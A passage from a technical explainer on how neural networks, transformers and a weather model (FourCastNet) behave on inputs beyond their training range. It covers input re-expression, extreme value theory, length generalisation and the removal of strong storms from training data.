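The tendency has exceptions. Images deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier produced a stronger internal signal than ordinary images and moved the predictions away from the constant. When a network estimated age from photographs of faces, its predictions drifted toward the constant for blurred images but rose for images with scattered noisy pixels. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

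### Larger inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A ReLU network's output can grow in a straight line or shrink back to a constant. Rocha and colleagues accept both findings and restrict their claim about unlimited growth to networks that predict unbounded quantities and have no normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. They also suggest that the number of inputs may matter, since the networks whose output shrank back to a constant had many inputs.

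However, normalisation and bounded outputs can't be the whole explanation. Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks without normalisation and in networks trained with squared error, whose outputs are unbounded.

A more convincing explanation is that the two groups make inputs unusual in different ways. Xu and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs that grow in magnitude while their direction stays fixed. Kang and colleagues test on images changed by rotation, blurring, sketching and the like, which mainly alters the pattern of pixels rather than making their values enormous. Their mathematical analysis also limits every input to a length of at most 1.

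The network in that analysis has ReLU units and no bias terms, so multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten. Its response to an unfamiliar pattern therefore grows steadily with the pattern's scale, but the response can still be weak because the slope β can be small in directions that the weights barely respond to.

The linear result is therefore the better guide when one quantity, such as a speed or a dose, goes beyond its training range and nothing inside the network rescales it. The constant result is better for inputs with many components in an unfamiliar pattern. Neither result is guaranteed to hold for large trained networks, and Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify when the drift will occur.

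Designers can use a network's tendency to move toward a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer to a ten-class image problem, with 1 point for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best constant predictions are −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so the network declined more often as images became less like the training images. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never declined, because its constant prediction is a mixture of classes and it still picks one of them.

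### Building the nonlinear step into the network

If ReLU networks fail because they continue curves as straight lines, they should do better when the designer supplies the nonlinear part of the calculation and leaves only linear steps to learn. Xu and colleagues tested this with graph neural networks, in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours.

In the shortest-path problem, a standard algorithm gives each node a provisional distance from the start. At every step, it adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting link and keeps the smallest total. The addition is linear, but taking the minimum is not. A graph network that sums over neighbours has to approximate the minimum with its ReLU parts, and the approximation fails for values unlike those in training. If the designer builds in the minimum, the network only has to learn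 the addition.

As predicted, the networks with a built-in minimum were far more accurate than the summing networks on larger graphs and longer links. The difference was smaller inside the training range. Building in a maximum had a similar effect when the task was to find the largest number of links at any node.

The training graphs still had to be varied enough. On counting links, networks did worse after training on rings, ladders or graphs in which every node had four links, because all the graphs in such a set have the same maximum or minimum number of links per node. For shortest paths, errors were highest when the training graphs had very few or very many links.

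A third task was to predict the motion of several objects under gravity. Xu and colleagues first gave the network masses, positions and velocities, and it did poorly at unfamiliar masses and distances. They then added, for each pair of objects, the mass times the separation vector divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity can be computed from the original inputs, but it already contains the inverse-square law, so the network had little more than addition left to learn. Accuracy outside the training range improved.

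### Re-expressing the inputs

Aguilar and colleagues also changed the inputs rather than the network, as in the gravity experiment, but used a sine wave. They trained a tanh network on values of x from −π to π and tested it from π to 3π, then trained an identical network on sin x and cos x instead of x. Both networks had an error of 0.3% inside the training range. From π to 3π, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%.

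The target, amount of data and architecture were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the input was expressed. Sines and cosines map distant inputs back among the training examples. This strongly supports the view that missing coverage caused the failure, but the case is very favourable because the target, sin x, was itself one of the two new inputs.

Taking logarithms turns a power law into a straight line, which helps only if the model continues in a straight line past its data. Distant inputs stay outside the training range, since the logarithm of 10 is still larger than the logarithm of 2. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2 and tested them up to 10. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. A neural network had an error of 83.3% when given the same logarithms and 85.1% when given the original numbers.

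TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, shows the same contrast without retraining. Its error on the sine wave fell from 226.2% to 0.1% when it received sines and cosines. On x², its error was still 85.4% with logarithms, because its predictions stayed within the range of the training outputs.

Physical laws give a less contrived test. In a simulated chemical reaction between two substances, each concentration's rate of change depends on that concentration and on the product of the two. Aguilar and colleagues trained models with both concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2, then tested them on pairs between 0 and 2 where at least one concentration was outside the training range. The test therefore included both smaller and larger inputs than the training data.

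| Inputs and model | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|
| Original concentrations, neural network | 0.5% | 24.4% |
| Concentration and product, neural network | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Concentration and product, linear regression | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The planetary data gave a similar result. A straight line in the logarithms predicted the periods of the outer planets to within 3.8%, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%. Both models had inputs that reflected Kepler's law, but only the linear model had the right form to extend it to the outer planets.

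Re-expression can also work when nobody knows an exact equation. Tissue samples from different hospitals are stained slightly different colours. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to detect tumours in images from three hospitals, and it scored 0.754 on images from another (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Converting every image to a common set of stain colours brought the new hospital's average colour from 3.0 to 0.4 standard deviations from the training average, and the score rose to 0.984. A random colour transformation gave a score of 0.631. Standardising the colours within each image gave 0.987, so the improvement didn't require modelling how dyes absorb light. The essential prior knowledge was that differences in staining have nothing to do with whether a tumour is present.

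A mistaken assumption can increase the error. In a periodic problem with four interacting inputs, Aguilar and colleagues got errors between 0.503 and 0.599 when they converted only some of the inputs to sines and cosines, compared with 0.353 when they converted none. The frequency mentioned earlier that was 10% too low did less harm, with an error outside the range of 0.258, less than half the 0.554 for the original inputs.

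Networks often fail to learn the right frequency from data. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested activation functions that contain a wave, including x + sin²(ax), in which training can adjust the frequency a. Networks with these functions consistently failed to continue periodic signals. In the simplest test, a single unit of this kind had to learn a function of the same form with a = 1. Training began with a between 0.7 and 1.3, but few runs reached 1. The others got stuck at nearby values where small changes in either direction increased the error.

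The methods that did best in their comparison trained a population of small networks, each with its own guess at the period, and concentrated on the guesses that fitted well. These methods don't need to be given the exact frequency, but they still assume that the signal repeats, apart from a possible trend, and that its period lies within a given range.

### Assuming a shape for the tail

Extreme value theory replaces an assumption about the whole function with one about how often large values occur. Engelke and colleagues give the standard formula for extrapolating from a high threshold u. If a share p₀ of values exceed u, the level that a smaller share p exceed is approximately

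u + (s/γ) × ((p₀/p)^γ − 1)

The scale s and shape γ are those introduced earlier. When γ is 0, the formula becomes u + s × ln(p₀/p). Very large values are relatively common when γ is positive, and values can't exceed u + s/|γ| when γ is negative.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 measurements from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and wants the level that one value in 100,000 exceeds. The correct answer is 11.5, but the largest measurement will typically be around 7, so a method that only returns observed values is bound to fall short. A normal distribution fitted to all 1,000 measurements would have a mean and standard deviation of about 1 and put the level at 5.3, which is lower than the largest measurement in many samples of this size. This estimate is too low because the fit depends mostly on the middle of the data, and a normal distribution has the wrong shape for the tail.

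Suppose the analyst now sets the threshold at 2.3, which about 100 of the measurements exceed. With s = 1 and γ = 0, the formula gives 2.3 + ln(10,000), or 11.5. The measurements are the same, so the improvement comes entirely from assuming a better tail. The same reasoning applied in the sine experiment, although the exponential distribution is an easy case because its tail follows the formula exactly.

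The estimate is also much less certain than that figure suggests. With 100 values above the threshold, the standard error of γ is about 0.1. If s stays at 1, a γ of 0.1 raises the estimate to 17.4 and a γ of −0.1 lowers it to 8.3. A lower threshold would leave more values to fit, but the formula approximates the far tail and becomes less accurate closer to the middle of the distribution.

With several quantities, the analyst must also assume something about whether their extremes occur together. Engelke and colleagues describe one approach that first converts each quantity to a common heavy-tailed scale. On that scale, a region in the far tail has about half the probability if it is moved twice as far from the origin. The analyst can therefore count examples in a nearer copy of the region and scale the result down, provided that the quantities keep rising together at higher levels as they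 do at moderate ones.

The formula requires only modest prior knowledge compared with Kepler's law. The distribution must belong to the wide class for which the approximation holds, the threshold must be high enough, and the process that produced the moderately large values must also produce the largest ones. The formula gives the frequency of large values, not the output for a large input. For the five squares, it could estimate how often an input above 10 will occur, but not what the square of 10 is.

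## Networks tested on inputs smaller and larger than those they learned from

Length is the easiest kind of input size to test because researchers can change it without changing the symbols or the rule for the answer. Most such tests use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and usually writes its output one token at a time.

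### Strings that are too short or too long

In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) tested transformers on strings shorter and longer than those used in training. They trained six transformers to make simple edits to strings of 0s and 1s, each on 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 digits. The table gives the share of new strings for which the whole output was right.

| Edit | 0–10 digits | 11–15 digits | 16–20 digits |
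|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a digit at the end | 59.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a digit at the start | 41.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the first digit | 52.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the last digit | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse the string | 0% | 84.4% | 0% |

The rule for copying is the same at every length, so a change of regime cannot explain these failures. The results for short strings also look better than they should, because at least 489 of the 1,000 short test strings must have had nine or ten digits, just below the training range. The test strings were all different, and only 511 strings of eight digits or fewer exist.

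Variš and Bojar trained separate English-to-Czech translation models on sentences grouped by the length of the Czech version. Each model did best on sentences close to its own training length. Models trained on short sentences produced translations that were too short. The model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens produced translations up to ten times too long when the correct translation had ten tokens or fewer. Its small training set, 0.4 million sentence pairs compared with 30.9 million for the shortest group, probably hurt its quality. But the shortage doesn't explain why its outputs were too long rather than too short.

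The researchers joined short sentence pairs end to end until each example had 51 to 60 tokens, to separate the effect of length from that of content. Models trained on two or three joined sentences per example translated long sentences about as well as a model trained on genuine long ones. Joined sentences contain no grammatical links across their boundaries, so most of the original failure must have come from length. However, a model trained on six very short sentences per example fell behind on test sentences of more than 40 tokens. It may never have learned to connect words more than ten tokens apart.

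### Written reasoning at an untrained length

Language models can write intermediate steps before an answer, called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch to write such steps for an artificial task. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. Applying them in that order turns LAMB into YNZO and then NZOY.

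In a test of text length, every training text had four letters. The models got every four-letter text right and every text of two, three, five or six letters wrong. They tended to add or remove letters to make each written step four letters long. For example, CAT should become PNG when each letter moves 13 places through the alphabet, then NGP when the first letter moves to the end, but a model making this error writes four letters at both steps. The outputs were further from the correct ones at two letters than at three, and at six than at five.

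Padding the training examples with blank symbols did not help, because the real text in each example was still four letters long. Performance improved when Zhao and colleagues regrouped the training text into segments of varying length.

They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage outside the training distribution. The length test supports a narrower conclusion, because if every training text has four letters, the data fit the rule "write as many letters as the input has" and the rule "write four letters" equally well. Their tests on larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, are stronger evidence. Those models had already read texts of many lengths, yet they showed similar trends after further training on the artificial task.

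Zhao and colleagues also propose a formula in which error depends only on how far the test length is from the training length, in either direction. They present it as a reasonable shape for the curve rather than a proven law. It doesn't fit the string-editing results well. Four of the six networks handled many strings shorter than those they trained on but none that were longer, so long inputs must cause some problem that short ones don't.

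### How a transformer represents position

For each token, an attention layer computes a score for every token it can attend to. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses the weights to average information from the tokens. This calculation doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so designers usually add information about position.

| Position encoding | What it supplies | What is new in a longer input |
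|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | A trained vector for each position | Vectors that training never adjusted |
| Sinusoidal | A fixed pattern of waves for each position | Unfamiliar combinations of wave values |
| Rotary | A rotation that grows with position, so that scores depend on distance | Larger angles between distant tokens |
| Linear bias | A penalty that grows with distance | Larger penalties |
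| None | Only the rule that each token reads earlier ones | More earlier tokens |

Rotary encoding uses rotations at several speeds. If one rotation takes 256 positions to complete a turn, training on inputs of 32 tokens covers only about an eighth of it. The network then has to continue a wave after seeing only a small part, much like the networks trained on short stretches of a sine.

Placing short examples throughout a longer window gives every position some training without using longer texts. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, consider networks that must do a task correctly wherever it starts in such a window. Tokens farther apart than the length of the longest example still never appear together in training, so the network could learn accidental links between them. Huang and colleagues therefore include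 a penalty on such links in their theory.

The network likely fails on short strings because it has learned how much to write before it stops. The translation models' outputs were too short or too long depending on their training sentences, which supports this explanation. Unseen positions cannot explain these failures, because a string of ten digits uses only positions that also occur in a string of fifteen.

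Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared 27 network designs, combining nine position encodings with three network sizes. They trained five networks of each design on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256, but none smaller than 8. They rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scored 0% and a perfect network scored 100%. A task counted as solved if any one network reached 90% at every size.

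No encoding succeeded on every task. Sinusoidal encoding worked for looking up the symbol at a numbered position among the first 20. Encodings based on relative distance worked for finding the last earlier copy of a symbol and reporting what followed it. Only networks without position encoding could track brackets nested to any depth, and only one network out of five in a single design did so.

The encoding affects whether a network finds a general solution, since the training examples were the same for every design. But the test is lenient, because only one of 135 networks has to succeed. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) observes that much longer inputs remain difficult to handle reliably, even with careful tuning of encodings and training.

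### Attention that spreads too thin

A longer input also spreads the softmax weight over more tokens, which can leave less for the relevant one. If one token scores 6 higher than each of the others, its weight among n tokens is e⁶/(e⁶ + n − 1), which falls from 96% among 16 tokens to 2% among 16,384.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that each item's attention weight must eventually shrink toward zero as the input grows in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, because the attention scores stay within fixed limits. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no item's weight can exceed exp(δ/θ)/n, where n is the number of items and θ is the temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the difference averaged 5.7 across attention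 units when the model read about 4,000 tokens of code, so a lead of 6 for the highest score is realistic.

They trained a network with one attention unit to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets. They also tried lowering the temperature automatically when attention was spread out. The second column of the table continues the calculation above, and the other two columns show their measurements.

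| Items | Weight if one item leads by 6 | Accuracy | Accuracy with adjusted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 61% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 28% | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 9% | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 2% | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The adjustment improved accuracy only slightly, so diluted attention was probably not the only problem. The top two values are also closer together in a larger set. If values are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the top two differ by 1/17 on average among 16 items and by 1/16,385 among 16,384. The network can then give the wrong item the highest score, and sharper attention would put even more weight on that item.

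The temperature adjustment helped more when a model could adapt to it during training. Veličković and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma 2B on thirty standard algorithms, such as sorting a list. The version trained with the adjustment did better on nearly all of them.

Replacing softmax removes the dilution more directly. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses entmax, which can give low-scoring items a weight of exactly 0. In one common setting, a single relevant item keeps all the weight at any length if its score leads the others by 2. With softmax, keeping 90% of the weight takes a lead of 4.9 among 16 items and 11.9 among 16,384. Huang and colleagues' mathematical model uses another remedy, multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input length.

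Dilution does no harm when the answer depends equally on every item. For example, a network can decide whether at least half the digits in a string are 1s by averaging them all. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers trained on this task up to size 32 still solved it at size 256. Dilution also can't explain failures on short inputs, because removing irrelevant items gives the relevant one more weight.

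### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Theorists describe such tasks with C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program can count how many earlier positions meet a condition and compare the counts. For example, a short program can test whether a string of brackets is balanced by checking that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. The same program works for ten brackets or ten thousand. No C-RASP program can determine, for strings of every length, whether the number of 1s is odd.

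Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised learner. For each maximum length n, the learner considers transformers that give the right output on every input up to length n/2, and chooses one that comes close to minimising a penalty on the number of layers, weight size, numerical precision and attention between distant positions. If a task has a solution whose complexity stays limited as inputs grow, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length n. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many possible algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so long enough training inputs rule it out.

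This guarantee covers tasks that C-RASP can express. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes a version that holds for exactly those tasks. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that plain C-RASP corresponds to transformers without position encodings, while an extended C-RASP includes some positional information.

The original theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), later work showed that no general procedure can compute this length for every C-RASP task. Tight bounds exist for a version with finite precision, but they are exponential. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) find in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* that lengthening training examples can be exponentially more efficient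 than adding more of them. This is a good reason to spend effort on longer inputs rather than on more short ones.

C-RASP predicts experimental results fairly well, even though the idealised learner searches much more thoroughly than ordinary training does. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that in earlier tests, transformers succeeded on tasks inside the extended version of C-RASP and failed on tasks outside it. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on tasks inside C-RASP at lengths up to 500, but got steadily worse on the other tasks.

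Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on 16 tasks. C-RASP matched 13 of the results on longer inputs, and the next best theory matched 10. The table shows some of the tasks, along with results for large pretrained models that answered without written reasoning.

| Task | C-RASP prediction | Small transformers, trained to 32, tested to 256 | Pretrained models at size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
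| Are all the digits 1? | Easy | Solved | Solved |
| Are at least half the digits 1? | Easy | Solved | Failed |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | Hard | Failed | Failed |
| Track brackets nested to any depth | Easy | Solved | Failed |
| Track brackets nested up to four deep | Easy | Failed | Failed |
| Find what followed the last copy of a symbol | Hard | Solved | Failed |
| Add two binary numbers | Hard | Failed | Failed |
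| Is this link in the graph? | Hard | Failed | Solved |

C-RASP gives the wrong prediction for finding a symbol because it can count but cannot select positions based on the input's content, whereas real attention can do both.

A prediction that a network will fail can also be correct for the wrong reason. On the odd-or-even task, Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on strings of eight binary digits, of which only 256 exist. With the largest training set, accuracy on the training examples stayed between 49.7% and 59.1%. The networks had not learned the task at any length, so their failure on longer strings is weak evidence about extrapolation. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that a solution is hard to find through training because changing any single digit changes the correct answer.

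### Adding numbers with more digits

Suppose a network that reads numbers as text has learned to add numbers of up to four digits. In its training data, the fifth digit of an answer, counting from the right, is always the carry from the fourth column. To add 48,765 and 51,236, the network must also add the 4 and the 5 in the fifth column, which it never had to do in training.

| Column, from the right | Sum | Digit written | Carry |
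|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes a sixth digit, so the answer is 100,001. A network that copies the fourth column's carry into the fifth place answers 10,001. Both this shortcut and the correct rule, which adds the two digits and the carry, give the right answer for every sum in the training data, so more four-digit examples would not distinguish them.

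Addition is also difficult for language models because they normally write the answer from left to right, and the first digit can depend on the last digits of both inputs. For example, 48,765 + 51,234 is 99,999, but 48,765 + 51,235 is 100,000.

The tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, can make this worse by how it splits numbers. Some tokenisers give each digit its own token, while others group up to three digits starting from the left. Grouping from the left splits the inputs 48765 and 51236 into 487|65 and 512|36, and the answer into 100|001. The second group of each input contains tens and units, but the second group of the answer also contains hundreds. Grouping from the right gives 48|765 and 51|236, which line up with 100|001. The model can then add 765 and 236, keep 001 and carry 1 to the other group.

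Training text also contains fewer examples of any particular large sum. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and 8.1 billion of five-digit numbers, so a model could memorise the answers to all the two-digit sums but would need a procedure for the five-digit ones. Small numbers are also more common in ordinary writing, since people count small groups and round large quantities. Some cases are rare even when five-digit sums are plentiful, as only about one random five-digit sum in 22,000 has a carry that starts in the last column and passes through the other four, like the one in the example.

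Very small numbers can cause similar problems. The number 0.000002 is a longer input than 2, and a model has to line up the decimal points before it can add the two numbers.

Altabaa and colleagues tested addition with binary numbers and kept leading zeros, so their tests varied the number of digits rather than the magnitude alone. Small transformers learned to add only short numbers, even when the training and test numbers had the same length. For longer numbers, accuracy improved with more examples and varied widely between training runs, which suggests that a solution was hard to find through training. None of the networks trained on numbers of up to 32 digits reached the required accuracy at every length up to 256 digits.

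Some researchers have trained networks to add numbers longer than those they learned from by changing the information the network receives about each digit's position. One method, position coupling, gives digits in the same column the same position label, so the network doesn't have to discover which digits to add. Its success suggests that much of the difficulty comes from lining up the columns rather than from adding digits.

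### Objects of different sizes in an image

Many image networks slide small filters across the picture, and a filter of fixed width can work well on objects of one size and badly on others.

A simple filter adds the brightness of eight neighbouring pixels and subtracts the brightness of the four pixels on each side. When it is centred on a bright bar against a dark background, a bar eight pixels wide gets a score of 8. A bar four or twelve pixels wide gets 4. A bar 16 or more pixels wide gets 0, because the added and subtracted parts cancel.

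A designer can fix this by applying the same filter to copies of the picture at several sizes. In a copy a quarter as wide, a 32-pixel bar becomes 8 pixels wide and scores 8 again. Training on objects of many sizes can have a similar effect by producing filters of different widths.

Enlarging the picture also raises the score of a two-pixel bar, but it cannot recover lost detail. If two objects differ only in features smaller than a pixel, their images may be identical, in which case no network can tell them apart. Real image networks combine thousands of filters, so this example shows how size can cause errors but not how large those errors are in practice.

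### Graphs with more nodes

A transformer can read a graph as a list of links, so a graph with more nodes usually takes more text to describe. In the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, a graph with 32 nodes took 100 tokens and one with 256 nodes took 772. The researchers drew node names from a fixed set of 256 so that larger graphs would not introduce unfamiliar names.

The simplest task was to say whether a particular link appeared in the list. Small transformers failed to learn it when the training data gave only the final answer, so size alone could not explain their failure on larger graphs. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled each link in the training data to show whether it was the one asked about.

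With these changes, networks trained and tested at the same size solved the task at 8, 16, 32, 64 and 256 nodes. At 128 nodes, the best network reached 87%, below the required 90%. The successful networks needed about 4,000 training graphs for 8 to 32 nodes and 16,000 for 64 and 256 nodes. When the training graphs had at most 32 nodes, one of the 27 designs solved the task on graphs of up to 256 nodes. Its position encoding represented relative distance and treated all distances beyond 16 alike.

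The network could therefore always represent a solution, but training on the final answer alone provided too little guidance to find it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra labels from the effect of moving the question. The small transformers failed at a harder task, deciding whether a path connects two nodes, even on graphs with eight nodes.

The labels for each link supplied part of the procedure, as did the minimum operation that Xu and colleagues built into their graph networks.

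### Large pretrained models, reasoning and tools

Results from small transformers trained on one task don't reliably predict how general-purpose language models perform. Altabaa and colleagues gave many of the same tasks to five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples of size 12. With written reasoning turned off, at least one model reliably found a link in a graph of 128 nodes, a task the small transformers had failed to learn from final answers alone. But none could reliably tell whether at least half of 128 digits were 1s, a task the small transformers solved with 256 digits.

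A list of 128 digits is short compared with the texts these models normally process, so unfamiliar positions are an unlikely explanation. The models had not trained specifically on this task, and a few examples in a prompt may not lead them to the right calculation. The way tokenisers group digits may also have mattered in the addition task, where the binary numbers in the prompts had no spaces. The newest of the five models is a small one from March 2026, so these results don't establish what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

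GPT-5 did much better when it reasoned in writing. With a medium amount of written reasoning, it solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions were tracking brackets, adding binary numbers and checking whether three numbered positions in a list all contained a 1. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the bracket failures to the unusual answer format. In the addition tests, depending on the format, between 3% and 25% of responses ran out of space and were counted as wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy considerably at some sizes but would not have changed whether GPT-5 passed.

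This result is much better than what Zhao and colleagues found with written reasoning, and the training data may explain the difference. Their models learned to write steps for texts of a single length, whereas GPT-5 has presumably learned from texts and problems of many lengths. OpenAI has not released GPT-5's training data, so nobody outside the company can say which test sizes lie beyond its training range.

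A model can also split a long chain of reasoning into segments of a familiar length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* describes a model that solves Sudoku puzzles in segments and summarises its progress between them. The segments in training and testing have similar lengths, although the total amount of reasoning can differ by orders of magnitude. The paper notes that this is easier than handling a longer input all at once.

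A model that can run code can write a short program to do the addition, and ordinary software adds whole numbers of hundreds of digits exactly. The model still has to recognise that the task requires addition and copy both numbers correctly. Huang and colleagues note that transformers trained to copy short strings often fail on longer ones with repeated sections, and a binary number of 128 digits contains many repeated sections. Large pretrained models have had much more training in copying, but if one of them drops a digit, the program will add the wrong numbers.

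## Experiments that remove the extremes from the training data

A model may do badly at the edge of its input range because it had few training examples there or because it had none. Researchers can rarely tell which from ordinary data, since examples usually become scarce before they run out. They can test this by removing part of the range from the training data and comparing the resulting model with one trained after the same number of examples were removed at random. Random removal leaves the whole range covered, but more thinly.

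Suppose a model has examples of y = x² at every tenth from 0 to 10 and copies the output of the nearest example. Without the 25 examples above 7.5, it answers 56.25 for the input 10, which is too low by 43.75. If we remove 25 examples at random instead, the example at 10 will probably remain and the answer will be exact. If not, the model will usually copy the example at 9.9 and be too low by about 2.

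A large neural network might do better than this copying rule by learning something from the remaining examples that also holds for the missing ones. A study of tropical storms tested this with a proper control, and the network failed on the part of the range left out of its training data.

### A weather model that never saw a strong tropical storm

FourCastNet is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

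They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level. Sea-level pressure is normally around 1,013 hectopascals (hPa) and falls as a storm gets stronger. In ERA5, a pressure of 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale. They prepared five training sets.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Strong tropical storms left |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | All |
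| Random removal | A quarter of the samples, chosen at random from those without strong storms | All |
| No strong storms | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics, also a quarter | None |
| No strong Pacific storms | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific | About half |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic | About nine in ten |

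The random removal also matched the seasonal balance of the set without strong storms. The researchers trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, 25 in all. They tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each network made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

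Forecasts of Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in one day in 2023, show the difference. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random-removal networks reached Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then strengthening very slowly. The forecast pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, so these networks predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

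The results for all 20 storms were similar. The full and random-removal networks did about equally well, although both tended to predict storms that were somewhat too weak. Losing a quarter of the data did no visible harm as long as the strong storms remained. This is good evidence that the lack of strong storms caused the failure, rather than the smaller amount of data.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, the paths of the Category 5 storms, and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms.

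### Why the forecasts level off or weaken

Sun and colleagues started some forecasts a day before each storm crossed 988 hPa. The networks trained without strong storms had some success on the first day, while the storm was still within their training range. The predicted storms then strengthened much more slowly near 988 hPa, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. This limit is less strict than the maximum output of a decision tree, but it has much the same effect on the forecast.

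Other forecasts began a day after the storm crossed 988 hPa, so even the starting conditions lay beyond the training range. The networks then predicted that the storm would weaken, although it was still strengthening. Sun and colleagues suggest that the forecasts were relaxing toward the intensities the networks had seen in training. This error is especially dangerous because a forecast of weakening is falsely reassuring.

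How the researchers removed the storms may have strengthened this effect. Part of FourCastNet's training uses the two time steps that follow each sample, so they also had to delete the two samples before every sample below 988 hPa. No tropical storm's pressure falls below 988 hPa in the twelve hours after any remaining sample.

Suppose that a third of storms at 990 hPa deepen to 980 at the next step, a third stay at 990 and a third weaken to 1,000. On average, their pressure does not change. Deleting the storms that deepen raises the average to 995, so a network that learns this average correctly will predict that storms at 990 weaken. The edited data therefore lack strong storms and also give misleading evidence about what happens to storms near the limit.

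A complete historical record has a milder form of this bias. It also stops at its strongest storm, but few storms come close to that limit, so fewer cases distort the average. The experiment may exaggerate how much a network trained on the full record would underestimate a storm stronger than any in that record. The experiment still shows that the network could not infer the behaviour of strong storms from that of weak ones.

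A lack of physical consistency doesn't explain why the full networks forecast strong storms better than the networks trained without them. In a real tropical storm, the inward push of air pressure roughly balances the outward effects of the wind's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that forecasts from both kinds of network broke this balance to a similar degree within about 200 km of the centre. The full networks still forecast strong storms fairly well, so enforcing the balance might not improve the others' forecasts.

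Giving rare storms more weight in the loss, a common remedy when examples are scarce, would not help either, because a storm absent from the training set adds nothing to the loss. Sun and colleagues think adding artificial strong storms from physical models is more promising, although nobody has yet shown how to insert them into realistic global weather.

### Strong storms in other places

The training set without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because the researchers had removed such pressures only from the tropics, and deep low-pressure systems are common at higher latitudes. By pressure alone, Category 5 storms would have been inside the training range.

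The storms at higher latitudes didn't help because they work differently from tropical ones. A tropical storm gets its energy from rising moist air, which releases heat as its water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A storm at higher latitudes gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its pressure can be very low while the wind at a given place is light. FourCastNet receives wind, humidity and other quantities along with pressure, so its inputs for the two kinds of storm differ greatly even when the pressures are equal.

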